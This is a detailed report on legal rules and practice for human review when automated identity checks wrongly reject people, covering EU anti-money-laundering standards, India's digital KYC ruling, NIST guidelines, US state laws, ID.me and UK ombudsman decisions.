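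The February text required a bank that checked someone remotely to use an electronic identity with a "substantial" or "high" level of assurance, or a qualified trust service, according to Springlex's copy of the relevant article, *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026). Those terms come from eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. The bank could check the customer's document remotely instead only if these means were unavailable or it couldn't reasonably expect the customer to provide them.

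A bank using the fallback would have to confirm that the applicant is the person pictured on the document. The images must be clear enough to recognise the applicant beyond doubt, and the bank must keep them for later checks. The bank must stop the process if the connection fails or any doubt about identity arises. The article does not require a person to make the comparison, so a bank could apparently use software for all of it.

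Under the February draft, banks would also have to justify each use of the fallback. The law firm HSF Kramer reads this as a clear sign that AMLA wants to prioritise eIDAS methods. The EBF, which represents European banks, asked AMLA to let banks keep their existing remote checks until the new electronic identity tools are fully deployed. In October, *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) described the standards as still covering documents and alternative digital methods alongside eIDAS credentials, so selfie checks seem likely to survive in some form.

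Logging in with an electronic identity should reduce false rejections for many people, because they don't have to photograph a worn licence in poor light. But applicants must first prove who they are to obtain that identity. If the issuer's software wrongly refuses them, they lose the easiest way to identify themselves to every bank. They then have to use the fallback method, which banks may have less reason to improve as fewer customers use it.

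AMLA's consultation text acknowledges that some people, such as asylum seekers, refugees and homeless people, have credible reasons for lacking a passport or identity card. Software built to recognise standard documents will often be unable to process whatever they have instead. If a bank then wants to refuse them, the human intervention in Article 76(5) may be the first time anyone considers those reasons.

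### Countries that required a human operator

Several European rules did not allow software to check an identity remotely without a human operator. They differ in what they require the operator to do.

| Rule | The person's part | Can software do the whole check? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's video identification rules (2017) | A trained employee questions the customer in a live video call | No |
| Spain's rules on recorded video (2017) | Trained staff check the customer's recording afterwards | No |
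| France's PVID certification scheme (2021) | A trained operator examines the evidence alongside software and gives the verdict | No |
| European Banking Authority guidelines (2022) | Optional | Yes, with liveness testing and reliable matching |
| ETSI's identity-proofing standard, TS 119 461 | Depends on the method the provider chooses | Yes, for some methods |

Providers of qualified trust services use this standard from ETSI, a European body that writes technical standards. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that these providers must have their biometrics tested by the end of 2026. The tests cover fakes held up to the camera, fake video fed into the data stream and the performance of the face matcher.

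This is a reasonable substitute for an operator if the aim is to stop impostors. In the experiments described earlier, a stricter threshold could remove false matches about as well as untrained reviewers. The substitute works less well for an honest applicant with an unusual problem, such as being unable to turn her head.

The older rules also aimed mainly at fraud, so the operators working under them don't necessarily help rejected applicants. In Germany, the employee must end the video call if the light is too poor to check the document. But a customer on a live call can turn on a lamp or explain why her name has changed, which she can't do if someone reviews a recording the next day. Of these arrangements, the German call comes closest to what many wrongly rejected people need, provided the employee has some discretion.

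Video calls for identity checks may become less common in Germany. *Germany*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird on the Banking Authority's draft, expects them to remain legal from 2027 only where an eIDAS method is unavailable, unreasonable or disproportionate. EU rules could therefore mean that fewer customers speak to a person during the check, while requiring more human involvement in the decision that follows.

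### The AI Act's line between verification and identification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes remote biometric identification but expressly excludes software whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Comparing an applicant's selfie with her own passport therefore does not count as high-risk biometrics, so the Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it.

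There is a mathematical reason to treat the two differently, apart from the legislators' concern about surveillance. A search repeats the comparison for every face in the database, and each is a new chance of error. At NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 comparisons, an honest person searched against a million faces would match about 100 strangers. Even if the software wrongly matched only one pair in a million, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

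1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

For high-risk identification systems, the Act generally forbids any action based on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that the same lookalikes tend to fool different people, so the second check may add less protection than intended.

The two-person rule may not protect bank applicants at all. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance. An applicant takes her own selfie, so a bank that searches it against a list of banned customers could argue that she was actively involved. She could reply that she agreed only to a comparison with her passport and did not know about the search. Her argument fits the purpose of the definition better, but the drafters seem to have had cameras scanning a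 crowd in mind, which favours the bank.

Fraud scores are mostly exempt as well, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. For other uses, the classification depends on what the software is used to decide. A system that a public agency uses to grant or withdraw essential benefits is high-risk, so a European agency that copied California's automated fraud filter might well fall under the Act. The same goes for software that ends a courier's contract, even if the face comparison behind the decision would be exempt at a bank.

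The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Its duties for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, alongside its plan to change Article 22 of the GDPR, the Commission proposed postponing these duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The dates matter less for banks, because Article 76(5) covers one-to-one checks that the AI Act omits.

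### Pragya Prasun and the blink test

Pragya Prasun is an Indian acid-attack survivor whose injuries left her unable to blink. In 2023 she tried to open an account with ICICI Bank, whose digital check required customers to blink to show that they were live. She could not complete the check, and the bank did not open the account. It made an exception after her case attracted public attention. Someone at the bank evidently already had the authority to approve her, but she had no way to reach that person through the ordinary process.

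Prasun and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court of India, and Amar Jain, who is blind, brought a related case. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) explains that the petitioners challenged the design of digital KYC. Some could not read a code on a screen, and others could not line up an injured face with the camera.

On 30 April 2025, two judges of India's Supreme Court ruled in favour of people who couldn't complete digital KYC checks. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* sets out the court's reasoning. Indians need digital KYC to open bank accounts, buy SIM cards and use government schemes, so people who can't complete the check are shut out of these services. The court held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. It also found that the barriers breached India's disability rights law of 2016.

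The court issued 20 directions to regulators and government departments. Several of them answer particular obstacles.

| Obstacle | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| The customer can't blink | Other ways to test liveness, and clear guidance that banks can use a video process that doesn't require blinking |
| She can't see the screen | Regular accessibility audits, and blind users among the testers of new apps and features |
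| She can't write a signature | Acceptance of a thumbprint |
| She can't complete a digital check | Continued use of paper KYC |
| The system has already rejected her application | Human review |

A reviewer alone could not fix all of these problems. A second liveness method, for example, lets someone like Prasun pass without being rejected first. Human review then helps people whose difficulties the designers did not foresee.

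The orders to test with blind users and to audit apps regularly may prevent more rejections than the right to review, because they can help people who would never complain. They also cost more, and a bank can pass an audit without measuring how many disabled applicants get accounts.

### What India's regulators changed

The telecoms department acted first but did very little. Department of Telecommunications' *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025), a circular issued 13 days after the ruling, tells phone companies to comply with the court's directions when they serve people with disabilities. It links to the judgment but does not explain how shop staff should serve a blind customer. The court had also ordered the department to change a notice from December 2023 so that customers could keep using paper KYC, but the circular does not mention paper forms.

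The Reserve Bank of India went further in August 2025, when it amended its KYC rules for banks and other financial firms. Under the amendment, liveness checks in the video process must not exclude people with special needs. It also forbids firms from rejecting an application, or a periodic update of an existing customer's details, without "application of mind". The officer concerned must record the reasons.

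In Indian law, "applying one's mind" means actually considering the facts of the case. Software can't do that in the legal sense, and the reference to an officer implies that a person has to consider each rejection. India's position on refusals is therefore much the same as Article 76(5), and India adopted it nearly two years before the EU's rule takes effect. The Indian requirement applies only to rejections, so it avoids the European uncertainty about instant acceptance.

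The Indian rule is weaker on explanations, because an officer who records a reason may not tell the applicant what it was. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how firms treat the officer's role. An officer who signs off hundreds of automated rejections a day could write "liveness check failed" beside each one and appear to comply.

The amendment protects more people than the court case concerned, because its rule on rejections isn't limited to disabled applicants. Simte points out that the judgment does not directly address older people whose irises no longer scan or manual labourers whose work has worn away their fingerprints. Under the amendment, a labourer who applies for a bank account is entitled to an officer's attention. But the Reserve Bank's rules don't apply to ration shops, where the same worn fingerprint can leave a family without food.

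## What do United States standards and laws expect?

No general federal law in the United States entitles people to a human decision when software refuses them a bank account. Federal agencies must follow stricter standards, which require their identity services to give wrongly rejected people a way to complain that is easy to find and use. Banks don't have to follow those standards, so their applicants must rely on credit reporting and anti-discrimination laws, which help only in certain cases. The newest state rules on automated decisions do little for these applicants.

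### Whom NIST's guidelines bind

NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines of July 2025 consist of a base volume (SP 800-63-4) and three companions, one of which (SP 800-63A-4) covers identity proofing. They apply to federal agencies' online services, except national security systems. Private firms and state, local and tribal governments "may consider" using them (Temoshok et al., SP 800-63-4), so a bank or a state unemployment agency can ignore them. They may still affect people outside the federal government, because a vendor may sell banks the same product it builds for agencies.

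The guidelines allow fully automated proofing at the lower two of three assurance levels, which set how confident a service must be about someone's identity. At the highest level, a trained agent must interact with the applicant in an on-site session. An agency that lets people apply by phone can therefore run the normal check without staff, but it needs a process for handling errors and complaints.

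How much that process helps depends on whether the standard uses "shall", which marks a requirement that a service must meet to conform, or "should", which marks a recommendation.

| Situation | What the service does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant complains about a failed check | Offers redress | Required |
| A one-to-many search suggests she is already enrolled | Has a person confirm the match before declining her | Required |
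| Her selfie doesn't match her own document | Offers a trusted referee | Recommended |
| Her name or address doesn't match the records | Offers a trusted referee | Recommended |
| Software detects signs of a forged image | Adds manual review to catch errors | Recommended |
| She is under 18 | Accepts someone who can vouch for her | Required |

A person must check matches found in one-to-many searches but not failed one-to-one comparisons, even though the failures can affect more genuine applicants. A service exactly at NIST's limits would wrongly match 100 of every 100,000 genuine applicants in a one-to-many search, and would fail to match 1,000 of them to their own documents. The distinction makes some sense because a search match suggests that the applicant has already enrolled under another name, and new selfies won't help her if the match is her twin. Someone who fails a one-to-one comparison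 can often succeed with a better photo, though not always.

If a service has people compare faces after the software fails, it must train them and test them every year, including on the faces of relatives and twins. Half-day courses didn't improve accuracy in the experiments described earlier, so the annual test may be more useful than the training. However, the guidelines call only for retraining people who do badly, not for moving them to other work.

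### What redress has to include

The identity-proofing volume requires the service to offer redress for failed checks, delays and other difficulties, and to assess whether its process resolves complaints. The base volume adds duties for both the identity service and the agency that relies on it. Applicants must be able to track their complaints and find instructions on a public website. Staff must review the evidence impartially, ask for more where it would help, and resolve the problem promptly. They must also know the applicant's other options for getting access.

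Staff who follow these duties would ask an applicant who changed her surname for her marriage certificate.

Agencies and identity services must have people available who can override "issue adjudication outputs generated by algorithmic support mechanisms". This phrase seems to refer to software that handles complaints, such as a chatbot that rejects an appeal. Read narrowly, the requirement doesn't extend to overruling the original face match. The broader reading, which includes the match, makes more sense because an impartial review would achieve little if the reviewer couldn't change the result.

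The guidelines' main weakness is that they require staff to act "expeditiously" but set no deadline. They also include no penalty or right to sue. An applicant could wait weeks for a benefit while the agency believed it was complying.

Temoshok and colleagues recommend that agencies track how many people seek redress and how long each case takes, which would at least reveal a backlog. They also recommend an "estimated adjusted fail rate", which corrects the failure rate for attempts that look fraudulent. That figure could make the system look more accurate than it is, because it may exclude genuine people whom the software wrongly suspects of fraud.

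### Trusted referees and people who vouch

A trusted referee meets applicants in person or on a video call and decides cases that the normal process can't handle. According to Temoshok and colleagues, people who may need one include disabled and older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by disasters.

Services must train referees to examine documents, spot forgeries and compare faces. Referees also learn to notice an applicant's distress or confusion, which can mean somebody is coercing or deceiving the applicant. If a name or address only partly matches official records, the referee must consider evidence of a recent change. If no reliable record exists, the referee may compare the applicant's strongest document with the others.

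The service must record why it used a referee, who the referee was, what evidence the applicant showed, which steps she completed and what the referee decided, with reasons for any refusal. Such a record could have helped Uber in the Manjang case, when it could not establish what review had taken place. Services must also have controls to detect staff who collude with fraudsters, which partly addresses the concern about bribery.

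A service may also accept an applicant reference, someone who vouches for the applicant's identity, details such as her address, or circumstances such as homelessness. The reference must first prove their own identity to at least the level the applicant needs. For example, a shelter worker with a passport could vouch for a resident who has no documents. The service may require proof of the relationship, such as a power of attorney or a professional certificate, and must explain the legal risks of vouching. Accepting references for adults is recommended but not required, and references don't help someone who knows nobody willing to go through the process.

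At the middle assurance level, services should also offer more than one way to verify an applicant. An agent can compare the photographs, or the service can post a code to the applicant's home. The code would not help the woman with the eight-year-old licence who has just moved. The service must send it to an address that appears on her evidence and that an official source has confirmed. Her licence shows her old address, so she needs a referee who will accept a recent letter.

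### When a fraud check fails

A service must document what it does after each kind of failed fraud check and give applicants a way to resolve the problem. It should also offer a referee to people who fail a fraud check in the automated process. If it does, it must give the referee a summary of what went wrong. The guidelines require a search of death records, for example, so a living woman wrongly listed as dead will fail that check. Taking more selfies won't help her, and only someone who looks at the record itself can fix the problem.

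Services must also prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct, because thieves could otherwise fix stolen data by trial and error. A message such as "Your address doesn't match" may imply that the name and birth date do. An honest applicant may therefore get only a vague explanation. A referee can help by asking for proof of address without revealing what the official record contains.

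### What services must disclose about their AI

NIST's requirements on artificial intelligence mostly cover what organisations must tell one another. Any organisation that uses AI in an identity system must document that use and tell the agencies that rely on the results. Developers and users of the software must tell organisations that use their technology how they train the models, describe the training data, say how often they update the models and share all their test results. They must also assess the privacy risks. NIST recommends, but does not require, that they follow its separate framework for managing AI risks.

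None of this entitles an applicant to an explanation, but it could help her indirectly. An agency that learns how few people with facial differences took part in testing can ask for a better test before it buys. The identity-proofing volume also requires services to publish their biometric and document test results. They can summarize the biometric results, but the summary must show performance across the demographic groups tested.

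### What a bank must do when it can't verify someone

Under the federal rule in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*), a bank must generally collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. It must then verify the customer's identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", so that it can form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is.

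The rule allows a bank to rely on documents, such as an unexpired driving licence. The bank may also use other methods, including contacting the customer, comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau's or a public database, and checking references with other banks. The rule doesn't mention selfies or face matching. If the bank uses these other methods, its procedures must cover customers who can't present an unexpired photo identity document and those whose documents the bank doesn't recognise. A homeless applicant can give the address of a relative or another contact.

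The bank must also have procedures for cases in which it can't form a reasonable belief about someone's identity. According to the rule, these should describe:

- when the bank should refuse to open an account;
- on what terms the customer may use an account while the bank is still trying to verify her;
- when the bank should close an account after verification has failed;
- when it should file a report of suspicious activity.

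The second item is the most useful to a wrongly rejected applicant. A US bank can open an account before it finishes verifying the customer, as long as it finishes within a reasonable time afterwards. If its software can't read an applicant's old licence, the bank could open an account with a low spending limit and ask for another document. The bank might prefer to refuse her, but federal law doesn't require a refusal whenever a selfie fails.

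Banks have some reason to be cautious, since examiners check their programmes. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and other agencies stress that collecting the four basic details may not be enough, and that banks should add checks to match the risk. But the FDIC (2024), a federal bank regulator, states that minor weaknesses and technical violations alone don't make a programme inadequate. A bank that accepts a marriage certificate after checking it carefully therefore faces little risk under that standard.

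The rule is weak for rejected applicants because it gives them no right to reasons, an appeal or a human reviewer. The only notice the bank must give customers is that it is asking for information to identify them. The bank must record how it resolved any substantial discrepancy and keep that record for five years, but the rule doesn't require it to show the applicant the record.

### When a refusal triggers an adverse-action notice

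Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that refuses someone an account wholly or partly because of information in a consumer report must send that person an adverse-action notice. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and states that the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The agency must investigate a dispute, usually within 30 days.

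This could solve the problem of the woman who moved house. If the bank found her old address in a credit bureau's file, she can have the file corrected and apply again. The law doesn't require the bank to reconsider, but her next application should pass that check.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives credit applicants an additional right. A lender that turns down a loan or credit card application must, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application, give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Applicants for ordinary deposit accounts have no such right, even if the same software rejected them for the same reason.

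It is harder to settle whether an identity vendor's result is a consumer report. To be one, the result must come from a consumer reporting agency, which is roughly a company that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. It must also bear on something like the person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or personal characteristics. Finally, someone must use it, or expect to use it, to decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other transactions.

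A face score fits the definition of a consumer report poorly if the vendor only compares two pictures that the applicant has just supplied. A warning from a vendor's database of suspected fraudsters, built from many banks' records, fits much better because it bears on the applicant's reputation and banks use it to decide whether to accept her. A product that confirms a name and address from commercial records falls between the two, and vendors often argue that identifying details alone aren't a consumer report.

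Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers a vendor also depends on the vendor's purpose. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a man lost a job opportunity after a search platform wrongly showed that he had a theft conviction. A federal appeals court held that the company was not a consumer reporting agency because it did not intend to supply consumer reports and barred its clients from using the platform that way. An identity vendor could try the same defence, but it would be weak if the vendor sold its product to help banks decide whom to accept. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring more of the identifying data held by credit bureaus under the Act, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

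### Disability and race discrimination

The Americans with Disabilities Act lists banks among the businesses that must make reasonable changes for disabled customers, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. An applicant who can't blink could ask for another liveness test or a branch visit. A bank that already identifies people in its branches would struggle to argue that a branch visit fundamentally alters its service.

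The Act's protection is less clear for customers of an online-only bank, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether it covers businesses with no physical premises. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), a court allowed a blind man to sue over the company's website and app because they connected customers to its restaurants. The same reasoning would cover the app of a bank with branches. A customer who sues under this part of the Act can win a court order, but not damages.

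Race discrimination is harder to prove. An 1866 federal law forbids racial discrimination in making contracts, including those for bank accounts. But in a 2020 case against the cable company Comcast, the Supreme Court held that the person suing must show that the outcome would have been different if not for their race. If a bank bought a product like Dingo, which rejected Black participants more often in the General Services Administration study, the higher error rate alone would not prove that race caused a particular customer's rejection. None of these three lawsuits involved an identity check, so applying them to one is an inference.

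### Colorado's carve-out for identity checks

Colorado's new law on automated decisions describes almost exactly the human review that a rejected applicant needs, but it excludes most identity checks. On 14 May 2026, the state replaced its 2024 AI act, which had not yet taken effect, with this narrower one. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, provided the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then.

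The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions on financial services, insurance, employment and public benefits, among others, if software is more than a trivial factor in the outcome. When such a decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain it and the software's part in it. The person can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision. The act defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and doesn't default to the software's answer.

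That definition is demanding, but firms must provide such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the worked example, the bank lost $81,200 by reviewing every rejection, so a bank in that position might argue that the law doesn't require it to do so.

A bank will probably not need that argument, because the act excludes technologies used for anti-money-laundering controls and for "fraud prevention, including identity verification". The second exclusion ends with "required under state or federal law". If this phrase limits the whole list, the act would still cover identity checks that no law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) lists identity verification as excluded without mentioning this possible limit.

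A bank's identity check would fall outside the act on either reading, because federal law requires banks to identify customers. But the exclusion may not cover every use of the result. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, it covers these systems only to the extent that they perform compliance functions. If the bank also used an applicant's fraud score to set her credit limit, it might have to explain the limit.

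Rules from the attorney general could clarify some of this. A draft came out on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, the draft details what counts as meaningful human review and when software "materially influences" a decision.

Opponents may delay the act. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 version, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected that the company might seek to block the new one. Skadden notes that a federal task force is charged with challenging state AI laws.

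### California's rules, and their gap for banks

California's privacy regulator has its own rules, which the state approved in September 2025. Businesses that already use software for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a firm can avoid them by giving a person a real part in the decision. Colorado's act also covers software that only helps a person decide. But it excludes fraud prevention, at least where the law requires it, while California's rules cover fraud detection at financial firms, according to Mondaq.

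A business must notify people before using such software on them. People can also ask about its logic and the result in their own case. National Law Review also lists rights to opt out and to appeal, though a business generally need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For an identity check, the appeal would be more useful than the opt-out because applicants can use it once they know that something has gone wrong.

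Under California's rules, significant decisions include denying financial services, such as deposit accounts. But the state's underlying privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this includes most of what applicants give a bank. Colorado's act covers some data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), but a rejected bank applicant can still fall outside both laws, for different reasons.

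| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| What brings software under the rules | It replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | It is more than a trivial factor in the outcome |
| Bank's identity check | Mostly exempt because of the data involved | Excluded as identity verification or anti-money-laundering control |
| Courier's selfie check | Probably covered, since the rules include independent contractors | Probably not, unless the courier is or may become an employee |
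| Human review | Appeal, which a firm can offer instead of an opt-out | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Can the person sue under these rules? | No | No |

In California, the courier is in a better position than the bank applicant. If an app's software suspended a contractor there over a failed selfie check, the company would probably have to let them appeal to a person or opt out of the automated decision.

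### What can a rejected bank applicant demand?

In most states, what an applicant can demand depends on why the bank refused her and what kind of account she wanted.

| Why the bank refused her a deposit account | What she can demand |
|---|---|
| A credit bureau's file shows her old address | An adverse-action notice, a copy of the file and an investigation of the error |
| A shared database flags her as a fraudster | The same, if its operator is a consumer reporting agency |
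| The software can't match her selfie to her licence | Usually nothing |
| She has a disability that prevents her from completing the liveness check | A reasonable alternative, at least from a bank with branches |
| Her passport shows her previous surname | Nothing, unless the mismatch came from a consumer report |

The applicant whose selfie failed can ask the bank to look at another document. The identification rule allows the bank to agree, but she can't use that rule to force a review if it declines. She is worse off than she would be in the European Union, where she could very probably insist on human intervention, or at a federal agency that follows NIST's guidelines.

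Her position is even weaker because she may not know which row of the table applies. A bank that used no consumer report can refuse her a deposit account without explanation, but she could get the same letter from a bank that used one and broke the law by omitting the notice.

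## How can a rejected person get the decision changed?

A rejected person's best chance is usually to reach someone at the firm who can check her identity by another method. The formal routes, from a complaint to a court claim, can take months or years and more often lead to compensation than to an account. The little evidence on how often each route succeeds comes mostly from ID.me, a private company that checked the identities of millions of unemployed Americans during the pandemic, and from published decisions of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms for free.

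### Trying again, or trying another document

A second attempt takes minutes and is worth making if the first photo was dark or blurred. Retries soon stop helping people who fail for a lasting reason. The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2024 decision *DRN-5123140* describes one such person, Ms J, a customer of the app-based bank Monzo. After she changed her phone, Monzo's system flagged a security risk and restricted her account. She had to record a selfie video to regain access. The video failed, and over the next ten weeks staff kept telling her to repeat it. She made at least four attempts. Monzo also kept telling her to use her old phone. She suspected that phone's broken microphone was causing the failures.

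Offering another document works only if the firm will consider it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4441516*, a Revolut customer had neither a passport nor a driving licence. Revolut agreed to consider other identification only after he complained, and didn't promise to accept it. In the service's *DRN-5932967*, an investigator saw nothing wrong in Revolut's refusal to open an account for a woman whose document wasn't on its list of accepted documents.

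### The video call: ID.me under load

Many wrongly rejected people need a trained person to look at more evidence, and ID.me offered this. Applicants first went through an automated check of their document, selfie and outside records. In an April letter to Congress, ID.me (2022) said 85–90% of users passed this check. It sent the rest to a video call with a trusted referee, who could accept other papers, such as a naturalisation certificate. By its account, only a referee could refuse someone. Agencies paid ID.me for successful verifications and logins, so it earned nothing by turning people away.

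Two early projects give some idea of how often people succeeded. Both involved claims that a state's own fraud controls had held up.

| | Florida, July 2020 | Georgia, from August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants invited to verify | 52,000 | 78,000 |
| Claimants who tried | About 13,500 (26%) | About 19,000 (24%) |
| Claimants who succeeded | About 11,600 (86% of those who tried) | Over 14,000 (about 74% of those who tried) |

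ID.me says the successful Florida claimants passed within 24 hours. About three quarters of the people invited in Florida and in Georgia never tried. As in California's freeze, it is unclear how many of them were genuine. It is also unclear how many of the nearly 5,000 people who tried and failed in Georgia were genuine.

The fallback, a video call, became very slow when too many people needed it at once. In April 2021, average waits exceeded four hours in 14 of 21 states, according to findings by two Democratic-led House committees reported in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). Waits averaged nearly six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota.

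A small change in the failure rate can cause waits like these. Suppose referees can handle 1,000 calls in an eight-hour day, and 10,000 people apply. If 10% fail the automated check, the referees just keep up. If 15% fail, which is the top of ID.me's range, 500 people are still waiting when the day ends, and the last of them has four hours of calls ahead of her.

ID.me stopped letting applicants book appointments because it found that this was "hindering efficiency". The change may have kept its referees busier, but applicants had to stay online for hours. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021, so some applicants were probably waiting on a borrowed phone or a library computer.

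Someone who failed the check could lose their whole claim. Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* describes "Lucy", a grocery delivery worker with two children in Houston. She said ID.me told her she wasn't the person on her driving licence, and Texas denied her claim in February 2021. She appealed through the state agency's website and repeatedly rang its helpline, which would keep her on hold for two hours and then cut her off. By March she couldn't afford her rent.

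### What ID.me claimed, and what Congress found

ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, said its face matching worked at "99.9% efficacy" and that the company knew of no eligible person who had been unable to verify, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Face matching could be that accurate and the automated process could still have a 10–15% failure rate, because the process also depends on documents and outside records. Claimants therefore could not tell from the 99.9% figure how likely they were to be verified. The House committees also failed to distinguish face matching from the whole process when they blamed face recognition for all of those failures.

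It is also unclear how well ID.me could support the figure. In a second letter to Congress, sent in June, ID.me (2022) said it bought its face-matching models from other companies and had no general data about their error rates. It also said it had twice looked for a link between users' skin tone and failure in the automated process, and found no statistically significant one.

The committees accused ID.me of misleading the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, while the IRS was considering a contract. At a meeting in April 2021, the company said the wait for a video call was "about 2 hours as of today". That could have been true that day, but it was at most half the monthly average in most of the states ID.me served.

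They also objected to Hall's claim that fraudsters had taken more than $400 billion in unemployment benefits. The Labor Department's inspector general had identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud and put all improper payments, including honest mistakes, at at least $163 billion. ID.me did not tell the committees how it reached its number, and one of the estimates it cited relied on Hall's own claim. The company replied that it was premature to call the figure baseless while government audits continued (Insurance Journal, 2022). An inflated estimate can harm honest claimants, because an agency that believes half its money is going to criminals will tolerate longer queues and more wrong refusals.

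New York had more trouble than most states. *New York’s Chosen AI Keeps Users From Collecting Unemployment*, a 2023 New York Focus article, reports that about 25% of the people the state sent to ID.me, just over 180,000, needed a referee. One claimant in Utica had spent almost six weeks trying to verify and was "pretty much penniless". The state comptroller found that the labor department had not tracked important measures of the system's performance, and said this made it hard to tell whether the people who dropped out were fraudsters or honest claimants who had become discouraged.

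### ID.me and its alternatives in 2026

In February 2022, ID.me announced that agencies could let people skip face recognition and go straight to a referee. *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (Hantz, 2023), an alert from the Labor Department's inspector general, still called the questions about fair access urgent. MeriTalk reported that 24 of 53 state workforce agencies used a contractor with face recognition at that time.

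The IRS had announced that it would stop using ID.me but kept using it. *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the IRS relied on ID.me alone for many of its services and had set no performance goals of its own for the company. ID.me sent the IRS weekly performance reports, but officials could not show how they had used them, according to Nextgov's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025).

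By July 2026, ID.me advertised more than 172 million members and 22 federal agencies on its *Simple, secure login* page. *Identity Crisis* (Kuttner, 2026) calls the company a monopoly and argues that citizens shouldn't have to go through a business to reach their government.

Login.gov, a public alternative, opened in 2017 and received about $187 million for improvements in 2021, according to the GAO. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Social Security, which has 105 million online accounts, uses both services. Login.gov is also adding mobile driver's licences, according to *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026). These should help people whose plastic cards photograph badly, but not people whose official records are wrong. None of these figures measures how long someone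 who fails the selfie check now waits for a referee.

### Going in person

Claimants in New Jersey waited an average of only six minutes for an ID.me call in April 2021. The state had also hired another company to check people in person, and the House committees cited New Jersey's example as a reason to offer in-person checks. This is weak evidence because it comes from one state, which may have sent fewer people to ID.me. But in-person checks should shorten the queue for calls, and they also serve people without internet access.

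ID.me began selling its own in-person checks in November 2021. By April 2022, New Jersey was the only state that had bought them, and claimants there needed an invitation from the agency to book one.

App-based banks usually have no branch to visit, and a face-to-face check at other banks doesn't guarantee a better decision. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5620190* describes a man who took his documents to an appointment at Barclays, where an employee declined to open an account. A few days later he applied online and got one, using a document the branch had rejected.

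### Complaining to the firm

A UK financial firm must reply to a complaint in writing, generally within eight weeks, but the reply may be no better informed than the original decision. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6023205* (2026), Revolut's app kept returning a customer, Mr B, to the selfie screen. Revolut's final response to his complaint, in March 2025, denied that there was a technical fault.

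Mr B sent 87 emails and several videos of the problem. Revolut eventually found that information from 2017, when he opened the account, was missing, so it could not verify his new selfie against its records, and probably no selfie would have worked. Once the technical team reviewed the account by hand, he got back in, more than three months after he had first complained.

### Taking it to the ombudsman

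If the firm's answer doesn't settle the matter, a UK customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An investigator gives a first opinion, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Ms J got her final decision about five months after going to the service, but other cases take more than a year.

Ms J won her case at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which found that after her second failure Monzo should have realised that the selfie video might not suit her and considered another method. The ombudsman accepted that Monzo had a valid concern that someone else had recorded some of the videos, but thought the bank should have done more to find out whether it was dealing with her. By his count, she had gone eight and a half months without her money.

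He awarded her £500 in total, plus 8% annual interest on her balance of several hundred pounds. He could not order Monzo to change its process, and his decision did not itself reopen the account. If she still couldn't access it, she would have to complain again.

Mr B received £150. The ombudsman took into account that his savings account held only £30, which he hadn't touched for a year.

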